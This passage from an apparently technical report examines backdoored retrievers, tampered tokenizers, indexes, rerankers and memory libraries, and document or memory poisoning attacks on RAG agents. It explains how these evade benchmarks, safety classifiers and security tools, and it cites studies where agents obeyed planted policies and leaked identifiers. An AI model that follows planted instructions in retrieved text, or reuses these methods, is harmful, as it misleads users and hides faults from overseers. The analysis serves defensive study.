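The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and searched a copy of Wikipedia. The researchers corrupted two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, and asked 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They scored answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

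Their simplest attack pushes useful passages down the ranking by promoting barely relevant ones. On ordinary questions, F1 stayed within 1.92 points of the original retriever's score and was sometimes higher. Inserting the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points on the same questions. With E5 on HotpotQA, for example, the corrupted retriever scored 54.0 without the trigger and 25.6 with it, while the original scored 55.5. The losses were larger on HotpotQA than on TriviaQA, presumably because an agent that needs several documents is affected more when useful passages rank lower.

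An inserted word might lower scores slightly even in a system without a backdoor, so tests with inserted triggers leave some doubt about how much of the fall comes from the backdoor. The researchers removed most of that doubt by testing questions that already contained one of the triggers, an ordinary English word. They collected 90 such questions from each dataset and left them unaltered. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the corrupted retrievers than with the originals. The word occurs in 0.8% of TriviaQA's questions, so users would occasionally activate the backdoor by accident.

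Another attack makes the retriever return one document already in the collection. The researchers chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article was among the top three results in every round, however the agent changed its queries. F1 was 22.5 to 30.1 points lower than on untriggered questions. The agent also searched for almost one extra round on average, although the retriever had not been trained to cause this. In one example, using a retriever altered further to hide the backdoor, the agent answered a question about the US president's helicopter with "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the cathedral article mentions.

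This backdoor also affected questions without the trigger. The cathedral turned up in searches for 1.8% to 2.7% of them, whereas the original retrievers never returned it. F1 on all questions without the trigger was up to 2.37 points lower than with the original retrievers. Someone who read the results of a few hundred unrelated searches might well notice that the same cathedral kept appearing.

The last attack prolongs the search. The corrupted retriever favours passages that are less likely to make the agent stop and answer. In the strongest of three settings, searches became 78% to 88% longer, the agent accumulated 81% to 87% more text, and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. On ordinary questions, F1 fell by up to 2.57 points.

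Those percentages correspond to one or two more searches per question. The average rose from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA, and at most 6 in 1,000 questions exceeded the agent's limit on text. A company that answers millions of questions would notice the cost of the extra searches, but only if a large share of the questions contained the trigger.

### What the attacker has to control

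| Attack | Control of the model | Planted texts | Knowledge of queries | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Contaminates its training data | 10,000 passages | None beyond the fact that people make mistakes | DPR and Contriever; no language model |
| *TrojanRAG* | Trains it | Yes | A trigger that users will type | Contriever and GPT-4o mini, in the retest |
| Li and colleagues | Trains it | Ten code snippets | One common word | CodeBERT; GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 |
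| Dai and colleagues | Edits its parameters | False passages and an instruction | The question itself | Contriever, SimCSE and GTE; six language models |
| Liu and colleagues | Edits its parameters | Five passages per question | The question itself | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and bge-m3; LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B |
| Xu and colleagues | Trains it | None | One word or symbol | E5 and Contriever; Qwen2.5-7B |

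Altering a model takes little computing power. Liu and colleagues edited a model for 100 questions in about 36 minutes on one graphics processor, and Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on a workstation with a single high-end gaming card. Code for the four most recent attacks is also public, so the skill required is probably falling.

Getting developers to use the corrupted model is harder. Many models on Hugging Face attract few downloads, and none of these studies tested whether developers would adopt a corrupted one. If developers did choose one, few technical checks would stop them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that Hugging Face has introduced model signing and automated scanning, but that few people use them and no standard check of a model's integrity works across platforms. Signing would help against an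 intruder who replaces a trusted publisher's file, but not against a publisher who signs their own corrupted model.

An attacker who contaminates training data doesn't have to publish anything, but the attack works only on organisations that train a retriever on that data. Most organisations probably download a finished retriever instead.

How easily an attacker can plant texts depends on the collection. A programming assistant that draws on public code or a support tool that indexes incoming email takes in text from strangers, while a staff handbook doesn't. Xu and colleagues' attack is the most worrying one for carefully curated collections because it doesn't require planted texts. However, it assumes that the attacker can train the retriever with passages from the same collection that the victim later searches. That is reasonable for Wikipedia or published scientific papers, which anyone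 can copy, but much less so for a firm's contracts. The experiments don't show how well the backdoor would work on documents that the attacker had never seen. Sending an employee to the wrong supplier contract would therefore be harder than the published success rates suggest.

To attack chosen questions, the attacker must predict what people will ask. This is plausible for questions that many people ask in nearly the same words, such as Liu and colleagues' example of a request for a company's customer support address. A trigger word requires less foresight, because it can activate the backdoor in questions the attacker never thought of. The attacker still has to choose a word that people use often enough to activate the backdoor, but not so often that the number of spoiled searches would probably make users complain.

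The tests also didn't include any retriever larger than Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which has about 596 million parameters, or any commercial hosted model, whose parameters an outsider can't normally change. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at rejecting irrelevant or false passages. But apart from the code study, the experiments that measured answers used mostly public facts, which a language model could have learned in training. It can't have learned a firm's deadline for hotel bills in training, so if the retriever returns the wrong rule, the model has nothing to check it against.

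## Which parts other than the embedding model can be corrupted?

A search can return the wrong hotel rule even when the embedding model is sound, because other software prepares the text that the model embeds and handles the resulting vectors. Most attack research has focused on the model's parameters. Dai and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues did not alter the document parser, the model's settings or the index, so their success rates don't carry over to those parts. We can still work out from how the search operates what changing each part would do to a ranking.

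### Parsers and splitters

A parser extracts plain text from PDFs, web pages and office files, and a splitter cuts that text into chunks. If the parser drops a table, no search can find what the table contained. If it drops the word "not" from a sentence, the embedding may hardly change, so the chunk keeps its search rank and gives the language model the opposite of the original meaning.

Splitting affects the ranking more directly. If an altered splitter puts the reimbursement rule A and the meeting-room page B into one chunk, we can roughly model the new embedding as the midpoint of the two old ones, scaled to length 1, which is (0.77, 0.64). The hotel question at (1, 0) then scores 0.77 against this chunk, down from 0.90 against A alone, so a page about choosing a hotel, which scores 0.80, now ranks above it. Real models don't simply average, but a chunk about two subjects usually matches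 either one less closely. A splitter can also cut in the wrong place, such as between the heading "Accommodation claims" and the sentence about 30 days. The heading may then rank first while the deadline is in a chunk that mentions neither hotels nor claims.

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in the foundation's list of AI security risks, gives the hypothetical example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé as white text on a white background. The parser extracts the hidden text, and the language model that screens applicants later follows the instruction. The parser in this example works normally, but a corrupted one could add the same instruction to the text it extracts from a résumé that nobody had tampered with. Someone who checked the original file would then find nothing wrong, and would have to read the extracted text to discover the change.

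### Tokenizers and settings

An embedding model comes with a tokenizer and a few small configuration files. The tokenizer splits text into word pieces and replaces each piece with a number, and the network receives only these numbers. If someone edited the tokenizer to map the supplier's name to a different word's number, the network would embed a question about the supplier as a question about something else, even though its parameters were unchanged.

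The damage depends partly on when the tokenizer was altered. If the altered tokenizer processes both the contracts and the questions, the name becomes the same wrong word in both, and they may still match. If the firm embedded its contracts before the change, the name becomes the wrong word only in the questions, which may then no longer match the contracts.

The configuration files control several other steps, including the maximum length of a text. If someone sets this limit below what the model accepts, the software commonly cuts off the text beyond it without an error. With a limit of 128 tokens, almost half of a 250-token chunk would not be searchable. The stored text would still be complete, so anyone reading it would see nothing missing, and the language model would receive the whole chunk if the retriever returned it.

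Another setting is pooling, which combines the network's vectors for each token into a single embedding for the text. Some models average the token vectors, while others use only the vector of a special first token. A model is trained with one method, so switching to the other produces embeddings that training never adjusted. Some models also use a short prefix to label each text as a query or a passage. Omitting the prefix shifts some embeddings more than others, which can reorder results with close scores.

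The last setting, normalisation, scales every embedding to length 1 so that the dot product equals the cosine. If the vector store ranks by dot product and someone switches normalisation off, the score becomes

q · d = ‖q‖ ‖d‖ cos(q, d)

and longer document vectors gain an advantage. Suppose that before scaling, A is (1.8, 0.872), with a length of 2, and B is (2.4, 3.2), with a length of 4. They point in the same directions as before.

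- With normalisation, A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.60.
- Without it, A scores 1 × 1.8 + 0 × 0.872 = 1.80, and B scores 1 × 2.4 + 0 × 3.2 = 2.40.

The meeting-room page now comes first. B ranks above A whenever B's vector is more than 1.5 times as long as A's, since 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. The query's length multiplies every score equally, so switching off normalisation for queries alone would not change the order. A store that ranks by cosine similarity would also be unaffected, because it divides by the lengths itself. A model whose raw vectors are all about equally long would show little effect.

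A change that affects only new documents could be worse. Suppose the firm's existing documents have embeddings of length 1 and new ones have length 4. A new document with a cosine of only 0.25 would score 1.00 and outrank the correct rule, which scores 0.90. New documents would rank above old ones on almost any subject.

An attacker can change a setting without the training data or computing power that attacks on parameters need. But most settings affect every search, so an attacker can't use them to target questions about one supplier. The tokenizer is the exception, because it handles each word separately.

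### Stored vectors and the index

Anyone who can write to the vector store can change search results without touching the embedding model. Each record links an embedding to a text. If an intruder swaps the links for A and B, the hotel question still matches A's embedding with a score of 0.90, but the store returns the meeting-room page. Both texts and both embeddings are still correct. An intruder can also falsify labels. Many systems filter by date, department or user before they compare embeddings, so a false label can exclude a document however well it matches the question.

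The index can also hide a document. Suppose it sorts ten million embeddings into 1,000 regions and compares each query only with those in the ten nearest regions, skipping roughly 99% of the comparisons. If the index places the reimbursement rule in a distant region, the search never scores it. Reducing the number of regions searched from ten to one would cause misses throughout the collection, mostly among texts near the border of a region. Healthy indexes also miss some texts, so one missing text is weak evidence of corruption.

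### Rerankers

In a small direct test, Dai and colleagues edited a reranker so that, for questions from Natural Questions, it would favour their planted instruction to trust retrieved text. Over 50 questions, the instruction's average relevance score rose from 0.000 to 0.999. The scores of other question-passage pairs changed by less than 0.005 on average.

The test shows that someone can edit a reranker's scores precisely, but it doesn't measure whether the language model then gave the wrong answer. Dai and colleagues describe it as a feasibility check and leave the full study to others. They also made a separate edit for each question, so the test doesn't show that all 50 edits would work together in one reranker. An average change below 0.005 may include a few large changes, and even a small one could reverse the order of two passages that scored 0.912 and 0.909.

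A corrupted reranker is limited further because it scores only the texts on the retriever's shortlist, and an unaltered retriever is unlikely to shortlist an instruction unrelated to the question. An attacker would probably do better with texts that are already close to the right answer. If an employee asks about a supplier's payment terms, a shortlist of fifty texts may well include an expired contract with the same supplier. The reranker could move that contract to first place and the current one to sixth, so that a language model that receives only the top five would not see the current contract.

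A trusted reranker is only a partial defence. It can correct the order of the documents on a shortlist, but it can't restore one that a corrupted retriever left off. A bad reranker is easier to replace than a bad embedding model because no stored embeddings depend on it, so a firm doesn't need to embed its collection again.

### The library that writes memories

A small change to how the memory library extracts, compares or saves notes can cause errors that persist after the conversation ends. Suppose the library replaces an old note when its similarity to a new one exceeds 0.85. If someone lowers that threshold to 0.60, "prefers morning trains" might overwrite "avoids night trains", although both are true. If someone raises it to 0.99, the outdated "lives in Nantes" might remain alongside "lives in Lyon". If the library attaches the wrong user's identity to a note, one traveller's preferences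 will appear in another's search results, even though the ranking works correctly.

The MemOS hijackers were well placed to make such changes, but the reported theft was of credentials. Cisco's demonstration used a script to overwrite Claude Code's memory files directly, so it didn't test a library that ranks or merges notes.

### Planting documents instead of changing a component

An attacker can poison the corpus without compromising any component, by writing a text that the retriever will rank highly and placing it where the system will collect it, such as on a public website or in an email.

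An early example from 2024 is PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues. It plants several passages to produce a chosen answer to one question that the attacker has picked in advance. Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, reduced this to a single passage that responds to any question containing a chosen word, such as a brand or a person's name. They adjusted the passage's wording to make the following quantity small:

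loss = (1/n) Σ [ sim(p, qⱼ) − sim(p, qⱼ + trigger) ]

Here p is the planted passage, the qⱼ are n ordinary questions, and "+ trigger" means the same question with the chosen word added. The passage thus moves closer to questions with the word and away from those without it. The result behaves much like a backdoor, although the attacker has only found a text with a suitable position in the existing embedding space. A passage that simply repeated the trigger many times never reached the top-k.

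The basic method requires copies of both the retriever and the language model, which an attacker can download if the target uses public ones. Chaudhari and colleagues also made the attack work on NVIDIA's Chat with RTX, a program that answers questions about a user's own files, without knowing how it was built.

A planted text has to get past the language model as well as the retriever. Dai and colleagues tested five such attacks on Natural Questions with three language models. One system prompt asked for a short, concise answer. Another dropped that request and told the model to check the retrieved text for false information and to use real-world knowledge. Dai and colleagues report that the average success rate fell from 82.3% to 22.3%. The results in their main table give a somewhat smaller fall, from 76.7% to 26.7%. Averaged over the three language models, those results are:

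| Attack | Retrieval rate of planted texts | Success with short-answer prompt | Success with checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction to give a certain answer | 80% | 69% | 25% |
| Invented passages | 48% | 59% | 19% |
| GASLITE, which tunes wording to the retriever | 100% | 86% | 31% |
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever | 96% | 87% | 32% |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 100% | 83% | 26% |

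The retriever found the planted texts in most cases, so the improvement came from the language models. With the checking prompt, the attacks succeeded 39% of the time on GPT-4o mini but only about 20% on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max. The instruction to check the text lowered the overall average success rate to 39% on its own, and the instruction to use real-world knowledge lowered it to 43%.

Some of the fall may have come from dropping the request for brevity, which Dai and colleagues say suppresses self-correction. The checking prompt may also have a drawback that these success rates don't measure. A firm sets up retrieval because its rules differ from common knowledge, and a model prompted to check what it retrieves might reject a correct but unusual deadline.

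An attacker could try to make an unaltered retriever return DisarmRAG's instruction by tuning the instruction's wording. Dai and colleagues tested three methods of doing this. Two got the instruction into the top-k results for only 34% and 15% of questions. The third, GASLITE, succeeded every time, but its text had a perplexity of 2,818, compared with 35 for normal text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a sequence of words. Text with a perplexity that high is close to gibberish, which a language model is likely to ignore. Editing the retriever avoids this problem because the planted instruction can remain ordinary prose.

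### Planting memories through normal use

If an agent records its conversations, an attacker can also poison the collection just by getting the agent to process a text. An early demonstration, *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), planted false records through a series of queries with an added hint that the attacker gradually shortened. In *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed only one interaction.

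They worked mainly with MemoryOS, which groups past exchanges by topic. To decide whether an exchange belongs in a group, it calculates

similarity = w × cos(exchange, topic summary) + (1 − w) × keyword overlap

where w sets the balance between meaning and shared keywords. The exchange joins every group for which the result passes a threshold. A later question first selects the most similar groups and then the most similar exchanges within them. The attacker's message has one part that ties it firmly to a topic, such as health, and another that pushes the language model towards a fixed answer. The second part has to work wherever it lands in a long prompt, among memories that the attacker can't predict. Three older methods of writing such commands failed completely in this setting.

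Tian and colleagues found that MemoryOS retrieved the planted exchange for 46.5% of later questions on the topic. When it did, the language model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time, so 35.6% of all these questions got the attacker's answer. On MemGPT, another memory system, 18.1% did.

The 46.5% figure gives extra weight to early questions because it equals the average of three overlapping measurements. MemoryOS retrieved the planted exchange for 61.4% of first questions, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. Over fifty questions, the same 76.6% would give an overall rate of about 27%. After the attack, the researchers added only conversations on other subjects. A real user who kept discussing their health would create more competing memories, so the planted one's retrieval rate might fall faster.

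The attacker also needs the parameters of the language model or a close relative. A command written for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 still worked 75.6% of the time after that model was trained further, but never worked on the 3-billion or 14-billion versions. Preparing the command on two sizes at once raised success on the 14-billion version to 64.2%. A command prepared on Qwen and Mistral models never worked on Llama. These percentages count only cases in which the system had retrieved the planted exchange. The attack is also better suited to systems that store conversations word for word. The travel agent, which saves short notes such as "avoids night trains", would probably leave the command out of its notes, although Tian and colleagues suspect that an attacker could adapt.

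An attacker can plant text in an agent's memory without contacting the agent directly. Tian and colleagues describe a compromised email tool that returns a message containing the attacker's text. The agent then records the text in its memory, where it would remain even if the tool were repaired.

*MemoryGraft* (2025) describes an attack on agents that save records of successful tasks and look them up when a similar task arrives. The attacker puts made-up records of successful tasks into an ordinary-looking file, such as a software project's README. The agent reads the file, stores the records as its own experience, and later imitates the unsafe procedure in them. The attack needs no trigger word because any sufficiently similar task retrieves the records, and it keeps working until someone deletes them.

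### How OWASP classifies these risks

The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications gives five examples: poor access control, leaks between users who share a store, recovery of the original text from embeddings, poisoned data, and unintended changes in how the language model responds. A tampered embedding model isn't among them, and fits better under the list's entries on supply chains and on data and model poisoning. A firm that worked through the embedding entry alone could tighten its permissions and check its documents without checking where its retriever came from.

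The 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) announced on 2 September, draws on thousands of real incidents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks supply-chain risks fourth, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, one place lower than in 2025. That ninth place is weak evidence about corrupted retrieval components because incident records include only attacks that somebody noticed.

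OWASP (2025) covers planted memories in a separate list for AI agents, published in December 2025. Its entry ASI06, on memory and context poisoning, concerns hostile content that an agent stores and continues to trust. OWASP's co-lead for the entry gives the Claude Code demonstration as an example, and the attacks in *InjecMEM* and *MemoryGraft* fit the entry equally well. An altered index or memory library fits less well, because it can return the wrong memory without any hostile text in the store.

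OWASP also has a tool for this entry. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes open-source software that sits between an agent and its memory and screens everything the agent reads or writes. This screening has a reasonable chance of catching a planted instruction, but it would be much less likely to catch a genuine note about the wrong traveller.

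## Why does the damage look like drift and not like failure?

A retriever that returns the wrong traveller's note still passes k texts to the next program and reports no error, just as it does when it returns the right one. A failed database usually stops an application or sets off an alert, but a memory stack with a corrupted component keeps answering, and a few of its answers get worse. People who run such systems call this drift, a change in outputs over time without an error or outage. Outdated documents also cause drift, so a compromise is easy to mistake for ordinary ageing.

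### A search always has a best match

Top-k selection compares scores only with one another, so a retriever set to k = 5 returns the five highest-scoring texts even if none of the texts in a store of ten million answers the question.

Developers can set a minimum score for retrieved texts, and common libraries such as LangChain and LlamaIndex support this. Using 11 retrievers and 28 datasets, *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested how well the top score separates searches that found a relevant text from searches that found none. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the better retrievers reached about 0.75 on ordinary questions. On questions that require logical reasoning, every retriever scored between 0.52 and 0.61.

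The gap between the first and 25th scores was more informative than the top score alone. When a system answered only the 10% of reasoning questions with the widest gaps, 74.1% of its answers were correct. Choosing questions by top score instead gave 65.8%, and answering all of them gave 63.5%.

Those retrievers were sound. A backdoor probably makes a minimum score even less useful, because it raises the wrong text's score. In the earlier example, the meeting-room page scored 0.99 with the corrupted model, while the correct rule scored 0.90 with a sound one, so any minimum low enough to admit the correct rule would also admit the meeting-room page.

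### Language models write fluently from the wrong text

The language model could still catch the error by replying that the retrieved text doesn't answer the question, and it usually does when the text is plainly irrelevant. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) gave three models five unrelated documents with each question. Two noticed the problem more than 99% of the time, and GPT-5-nano did 94% of the time. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that consistently poor retrieval may even help models recognise that they can't answer. An attacker who wrecked the whole search would therefore cause many refusals, and users would complain.

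Text that is on the right subject but lacks the answer is harder to reject. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading models of that year often gave a wrong answer in this situation instead of declining. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 model variants on flawed texts. The best score for correct refusals was 73.0% with a single document and 47.4% with several, under a strict rule that counted a refusal only if the model also identified the kind of flaw.

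Newer models do better, but they vary widely. The reading test SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that its passages seem to answer but don't. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that frontier models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of these unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without further training answered 29% to 51%. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests complete RAG systems, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3 Flash correctly declined 59% to 71% of unanswerable questions after one search. When the systems could search repeatedly, they correctly declined only 42% to 67%.

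These figures probably overstate the protection against a backdoor. The firm's corrupted model returns a contract that contains payment terms, so the language model finds an answer and nothing prompts it to decline. Joren and colleagues allow for this by counting a text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, even an incorrect one.

Citations don't reveal the problem either. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) examined 3,000 answers from each of several systems that nobody had attacked. Excluding questions written to expose gaps in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and Gemini gave 70. Citations accompanied 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers and all of Gemini's.

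Sometimes the language model ignores the bad text and answers correctly from its training. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did this on scientific questions when the retrieved text was noisy, and they still outscored systems that kept to their sources. This helps the user but hides the faulty search. A firm that tests its assistant with public facts could see excellent results while the assistant gives wrong answers about the firm's own contracts.

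### Why the average barely moves

Many teams judge an assistant by the average score of its answers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that answers score from 0 to 100, that the supplier's name appears in 0.5% of questions, and that the backdoor costs each of those questions 30 points. The average falls by

0.005 × 30 = 0.15 points

Scores vary a great deal from one question to the next, so a fall this small could easily be chance. If the standard deviation is 40 points, the average of n questions has a standard error of 40/√n. Analysts commonly take a change seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which here requires

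2 × 40/√n = 0.15, so n = (80/0.15)² ≈ 284,000 questions

An assistant that handles 1,000 questions a week would need almost five and a half years to collect them.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats the old average as exactly known. If the firm estimates both averages from separate sets of questions, it needs about 569,000 in each. Even then, a true change of exactly two standard errors crosses the threshold only about half the time. Under the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many questions.

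Asking both versions of the system the same questions sharply reduces the number of questions needed. With separate samples, one set may contain more hard questions than the other, but when both versions answer the same question, its difficulty cancels out of the difference between their scores. In this example, the difference is zero for 99.5% of questions and −30 for the rest, so its standard deviation is about 2.1 points instead of 40. The average drop then reaches two standard errors with about 800 questions.

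That calculation assumes that a language model gives the same answer every time, which it rarely does. Suppose repeated answers to one question vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The same arithmetic then gives:

| Comparison | Questions needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|
| Separate questions for each version | 569,000 each |
| New average against an exactly known old one | 284,000 |
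| Same questions, one answer from each version | 143,000 |
| Same questions, ten answers averaged | 15,000 |
| Same questions, no variation between runs | 800 |

Averaging ten answers per question reduces the number of questions needed but barely reduces computing, since each version still has to produce about 150,000 answers. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that variation between runs usually adds more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions does. Wang calculates that pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 11 points to between 2 and 4. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how large a difference chance alone produces.

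Search results vary much less than answers. An unchanged retriever with an unchanged index normally returns the same list each time, so a team that compares lists comes close to the noise-free case in the table's last row. In that case, a single changed result is informative, and a set of about 600 questions has a 95% chance of including at least one that mentions the supplier.

But pairing doesn't help a firm that installed the corrupted model on the first day, because it has no older version to compare. It also doesn't help if the test questions never mention the supplier, because the difference is then zero however many questions the firm asks.

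### What public benchmarks reveal

Developers often choose an embedding model by its scores on public tests such as BEIR, a collection of search datasets. Dai and colleagues ran the retriever Contriever on BEIR before and after their edits. This table gives Recall@100, the percentage of relevant passages that appear in the top 100 results, and the change in percentage points as the number of attacked questions grows:

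| Dataset | Unedited | 1 question | 10 questions | 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 77.32% | −1.13 | −1.44 | −3.61 |
| HotpotQA | 70.64% | −0.39 | −1.79 | −3.25 |
| MS MARCO | 67.12% | −0.12 | −1.62 | −3.40 |

For a single question, most differences are within 1%, though Dai and colleagues describe all of them that way. The fall on Natural Questions is slightly larger, and their full results for 13 datasets include a fall of 2.0 points on one dataset and a rise of 2.8 on another, both in a measure of how high the first relevant passage ranks. How far scores fall also depends on the model. The same kind of edit lowered scores on Natural Questions by less than 0.3 points for SimCSE but by 2.3 to 3.5 for GTE.

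An attack on 25 questions is easier to notice. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a paired test with about 1,000 questions can detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, so a careful evaluator could detect a loss of this size. But the evaluator would need the original model and a reason to expect equal scores, and nobody expects a specialised variant to match the original's scores. EchoesML's legitimate fine-tuning of bge-m3 raised the model's success rate on Georgian queries by 21 points, and a change of one or two points in either direction would attract no attention next to that gain.

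Cruder methods cause obvious damage. When Dai and colleagues trained the retriever directly to match the chosen question with the planted instruction, Recall@100 fell by 32 to 77 points on the seven datasets they report. On HotpotQA, it fell from about 71% to about 1%. Leaving out the penalty that keeps the chosen question near its old position lowered recall by 31 to 67 points.

A corrupted model can even look like an improvement. In the same team's retest on Natural Questions, the TrojanRAG retriever's recall (the share of relevant passages it found) was 2.3 points higher than the original's, and a measure of overall ranking quality was 7.2 points higher. A developer who tested only on that dataset would have preferred the backdoored version. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, its recall fell by 7 points or more.

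### Harmless changes with the same symptoms

Suppose an engineer learns that the assistant has started to give the wrong deadline for hotel bills. A corrupted model could be the cause, but it is more likely that somebody uploaded a page of hotel recommendations last week. If the new page's embedding is (0.95, 0.312), it scores 0.95 against the hotel question and outranks the reimbursement rule, which scores 0.90. With k = 1, the search then returns only the new page, even though every component is working correctly.

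Other routine work has similar effects. A new version of the language model may produce different answers from the same passages. A new embedding model changes the position of every text, which improves retrieval for some questions and worsens it for others. Rebuilding an approximate index can change which texts it misses. Users' questions also change, so an assistant's average score may fall in a month when staff ask about a complicated new pension scheme.

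Such changes happen all the time, and nobody has reported a corrupted embedding model in real use, so it is reasonable for the engineer to blame last week's upload. But the usual repairs can resolve the complaint without removing the cause. Raising k, for example, may bring the correct rule back into the prompt, and the engineer then closes the case. The backdoor remains and may still spoil the answers to other questions that mention the supplier.

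### Errors that agents save

A false note, such as the travel agent's "accepts night trains", can turn up in later searches even without a trigger and lead the agent to write another false note.

A simple model shows how far this can go. If each false note leads on average to r further false notes before somebody corrects it, the first one produces a total of

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), provided r is less than 1

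With r = 0.5 the total is 2, and with r = 0.9 it is 10. If r reaches 1, the total keeps growing until someone intervenes. No study cited here measures r for a corrupted retriever, and r surely differs between systems. An agent that saves a few short notes about a user's preferences should have a lower r than one that saves everything it writes.

These secondary errors also mislead investigators. By the time someone complains, the agent may be drawing on a note it wrote weeks earlier, and the original search may no longer be in the logs.

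### Blaming the language model

*The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an organisation sees misconduct by its agents and has to find the cause. In its example, a company's reports keep revealing customer numbers. The company blames the language model and retrains it, but the problem returns because the cause is a document in the agents' shared memory.

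They built a chain of three agents that retrieves company policies, summarises the obligations and writes a report. All three searched one vector store of 90 genuine background documents, and each search returned the top three texts. The embedding model was the popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2. After each session, the system saved the agents' outputs to the same store. The attacker's only step was to upload a document that looked like a compliance policy and led the agents to include a forbidden identifier, such as an account number or a patient number.

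Of 70 such documents, 65 caused harm and passed the two classifiers used as the main test. With the main language model, gpt-oss-20b, planting a document raised the share of rule-breaking outputs by 69 percentage points on average. With four other small models, the rise was 51 to 64 points. The measured harm depends heavily on the counting method. A plain text search found the forbidden field in 19% of outputs, while a count that added a language model's judgement found it in 88%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without naming it.

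According to the paper's abstract, four safety classifiers (models that label text as safe or harmful) detected nothing at 510 checkpoints. The detailed results support this for only two, AprielGuard and Granite Guardian, and put the number of checkpoints at 508. LlamaGuard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents at upload. The main finding still holds in a weaker form, since AprielGuard missed every case even though its developers trained it specifically on memory poisoning.

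The researchers then used three automated methods to find the cause of 64 failures. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third returned "memory_ambiguous" every time. The abstract reports that the attribution system attributed all 64 to the model, which is true only of the first method. Ahad and colleagues compare these results with a 53.5% success rate on ordinary failures, but that figure comes from a different task, naming the agent responsible. The experiment is better evidence that the tools couldn't reliably identify the memory as the cause than that they will always attribute failures to the model.

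In 59 of the 65 effective cases, gpt-oss-20b cited the planted document in its written reasoning as the authority for including the identifier. The classifiers received only the finished report, not the reasoning. These citations also limit the paper's theorem that no audit of the model alone can distinguish poisoned memory from a misaligned model. An auditor who read the reasoning and asked the compliance department about the cited policy could have identified the cause in most of these cases.

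The percentages describe attacks that use an uploaded document, so they don't apply to a backdoored retriever. But both attacks are hard to diagnose, because the logs contain a fluent answer and plausible documents, and replacing the language model doesn't remove the cause. The auditor's phone call would help less with a corrupted retriever, because the compliance department would confirm that the cited document was genuine.

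### Is "drift" the right word?

For the affected questions, the damage happens all at once. If the assistant answers a question about the supplier correctly on the last day with the sound model, it gets the same question wrong as soon as the corrupted model replaces it. The loss is 30 points on that first day and the same a year later.

The damage looks gradual because of how people use and measure the system. A dashboard that plots a 30-day average spreads a sudden fall over 30 days. If the share of questions that mention the supplier grows from 0.1% to 0.5% over a year, the shortfall in the average grows from 0.03 to 0.15 points, even though the model hasn't changed since it was installed.

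Ahad and colleagues saw the same abrupt change with planted documents. About a third of the effective ones made all three agents break the rule immediately. The researchers also followed the 14 strongest documents over 20 sessions with four language models. A score for keeping the rule had fallen to 19% of its initial value by session five, the first measurement after the start, and was still at that level at session 20.

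Real decay usually spreads over many questions and deepens with time. Rules in a handbook lapse one after another, and a growing store contains more near matches that compete for the same few places in the search results. A fall of 0.15 points in the average score might mean that every question lost 0.15 points or that one in 200 lost 30. Breaking the scores down by subject would distinguish the two cases, provided the supplier was one of the subjects.

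When an agent saves its errors, a sudden fault can start a decline that really is gradual. Harmless memories may cause a decline too. Ahad and colleagues cite two studies in which agents became less safe as they accumulated memories or gained more access to retrieval, with no attacker involved. But the average safety score rose to about 1.14 times its starting value in their own comparison runs without a planted document. So if a firm's agents get worse as their memory fills up, the extra memories may not be the reason.

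## Why do conventional security tools miss it?

A firm that can't tell a corrupted model from ordinary ageing by reading its answers would prefer to stop the model when somebody downloads or installs it. Most firms already check new software at those points with tools that look for hostile code, known flaws, altered files and data leaving the network. A corrupted embedding model need not involve any of these.

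Suppose an attacker trains a version of bge-m3 that handles purchasing contracts well but misplaces questions that mention one supplier. The attacker publishes it on Hugging Face under a new account, with a full description and a valid digital signature. An engineer at the firm downloads it, tests it and installs it in the assistant. The firm's tools would report roughly this:

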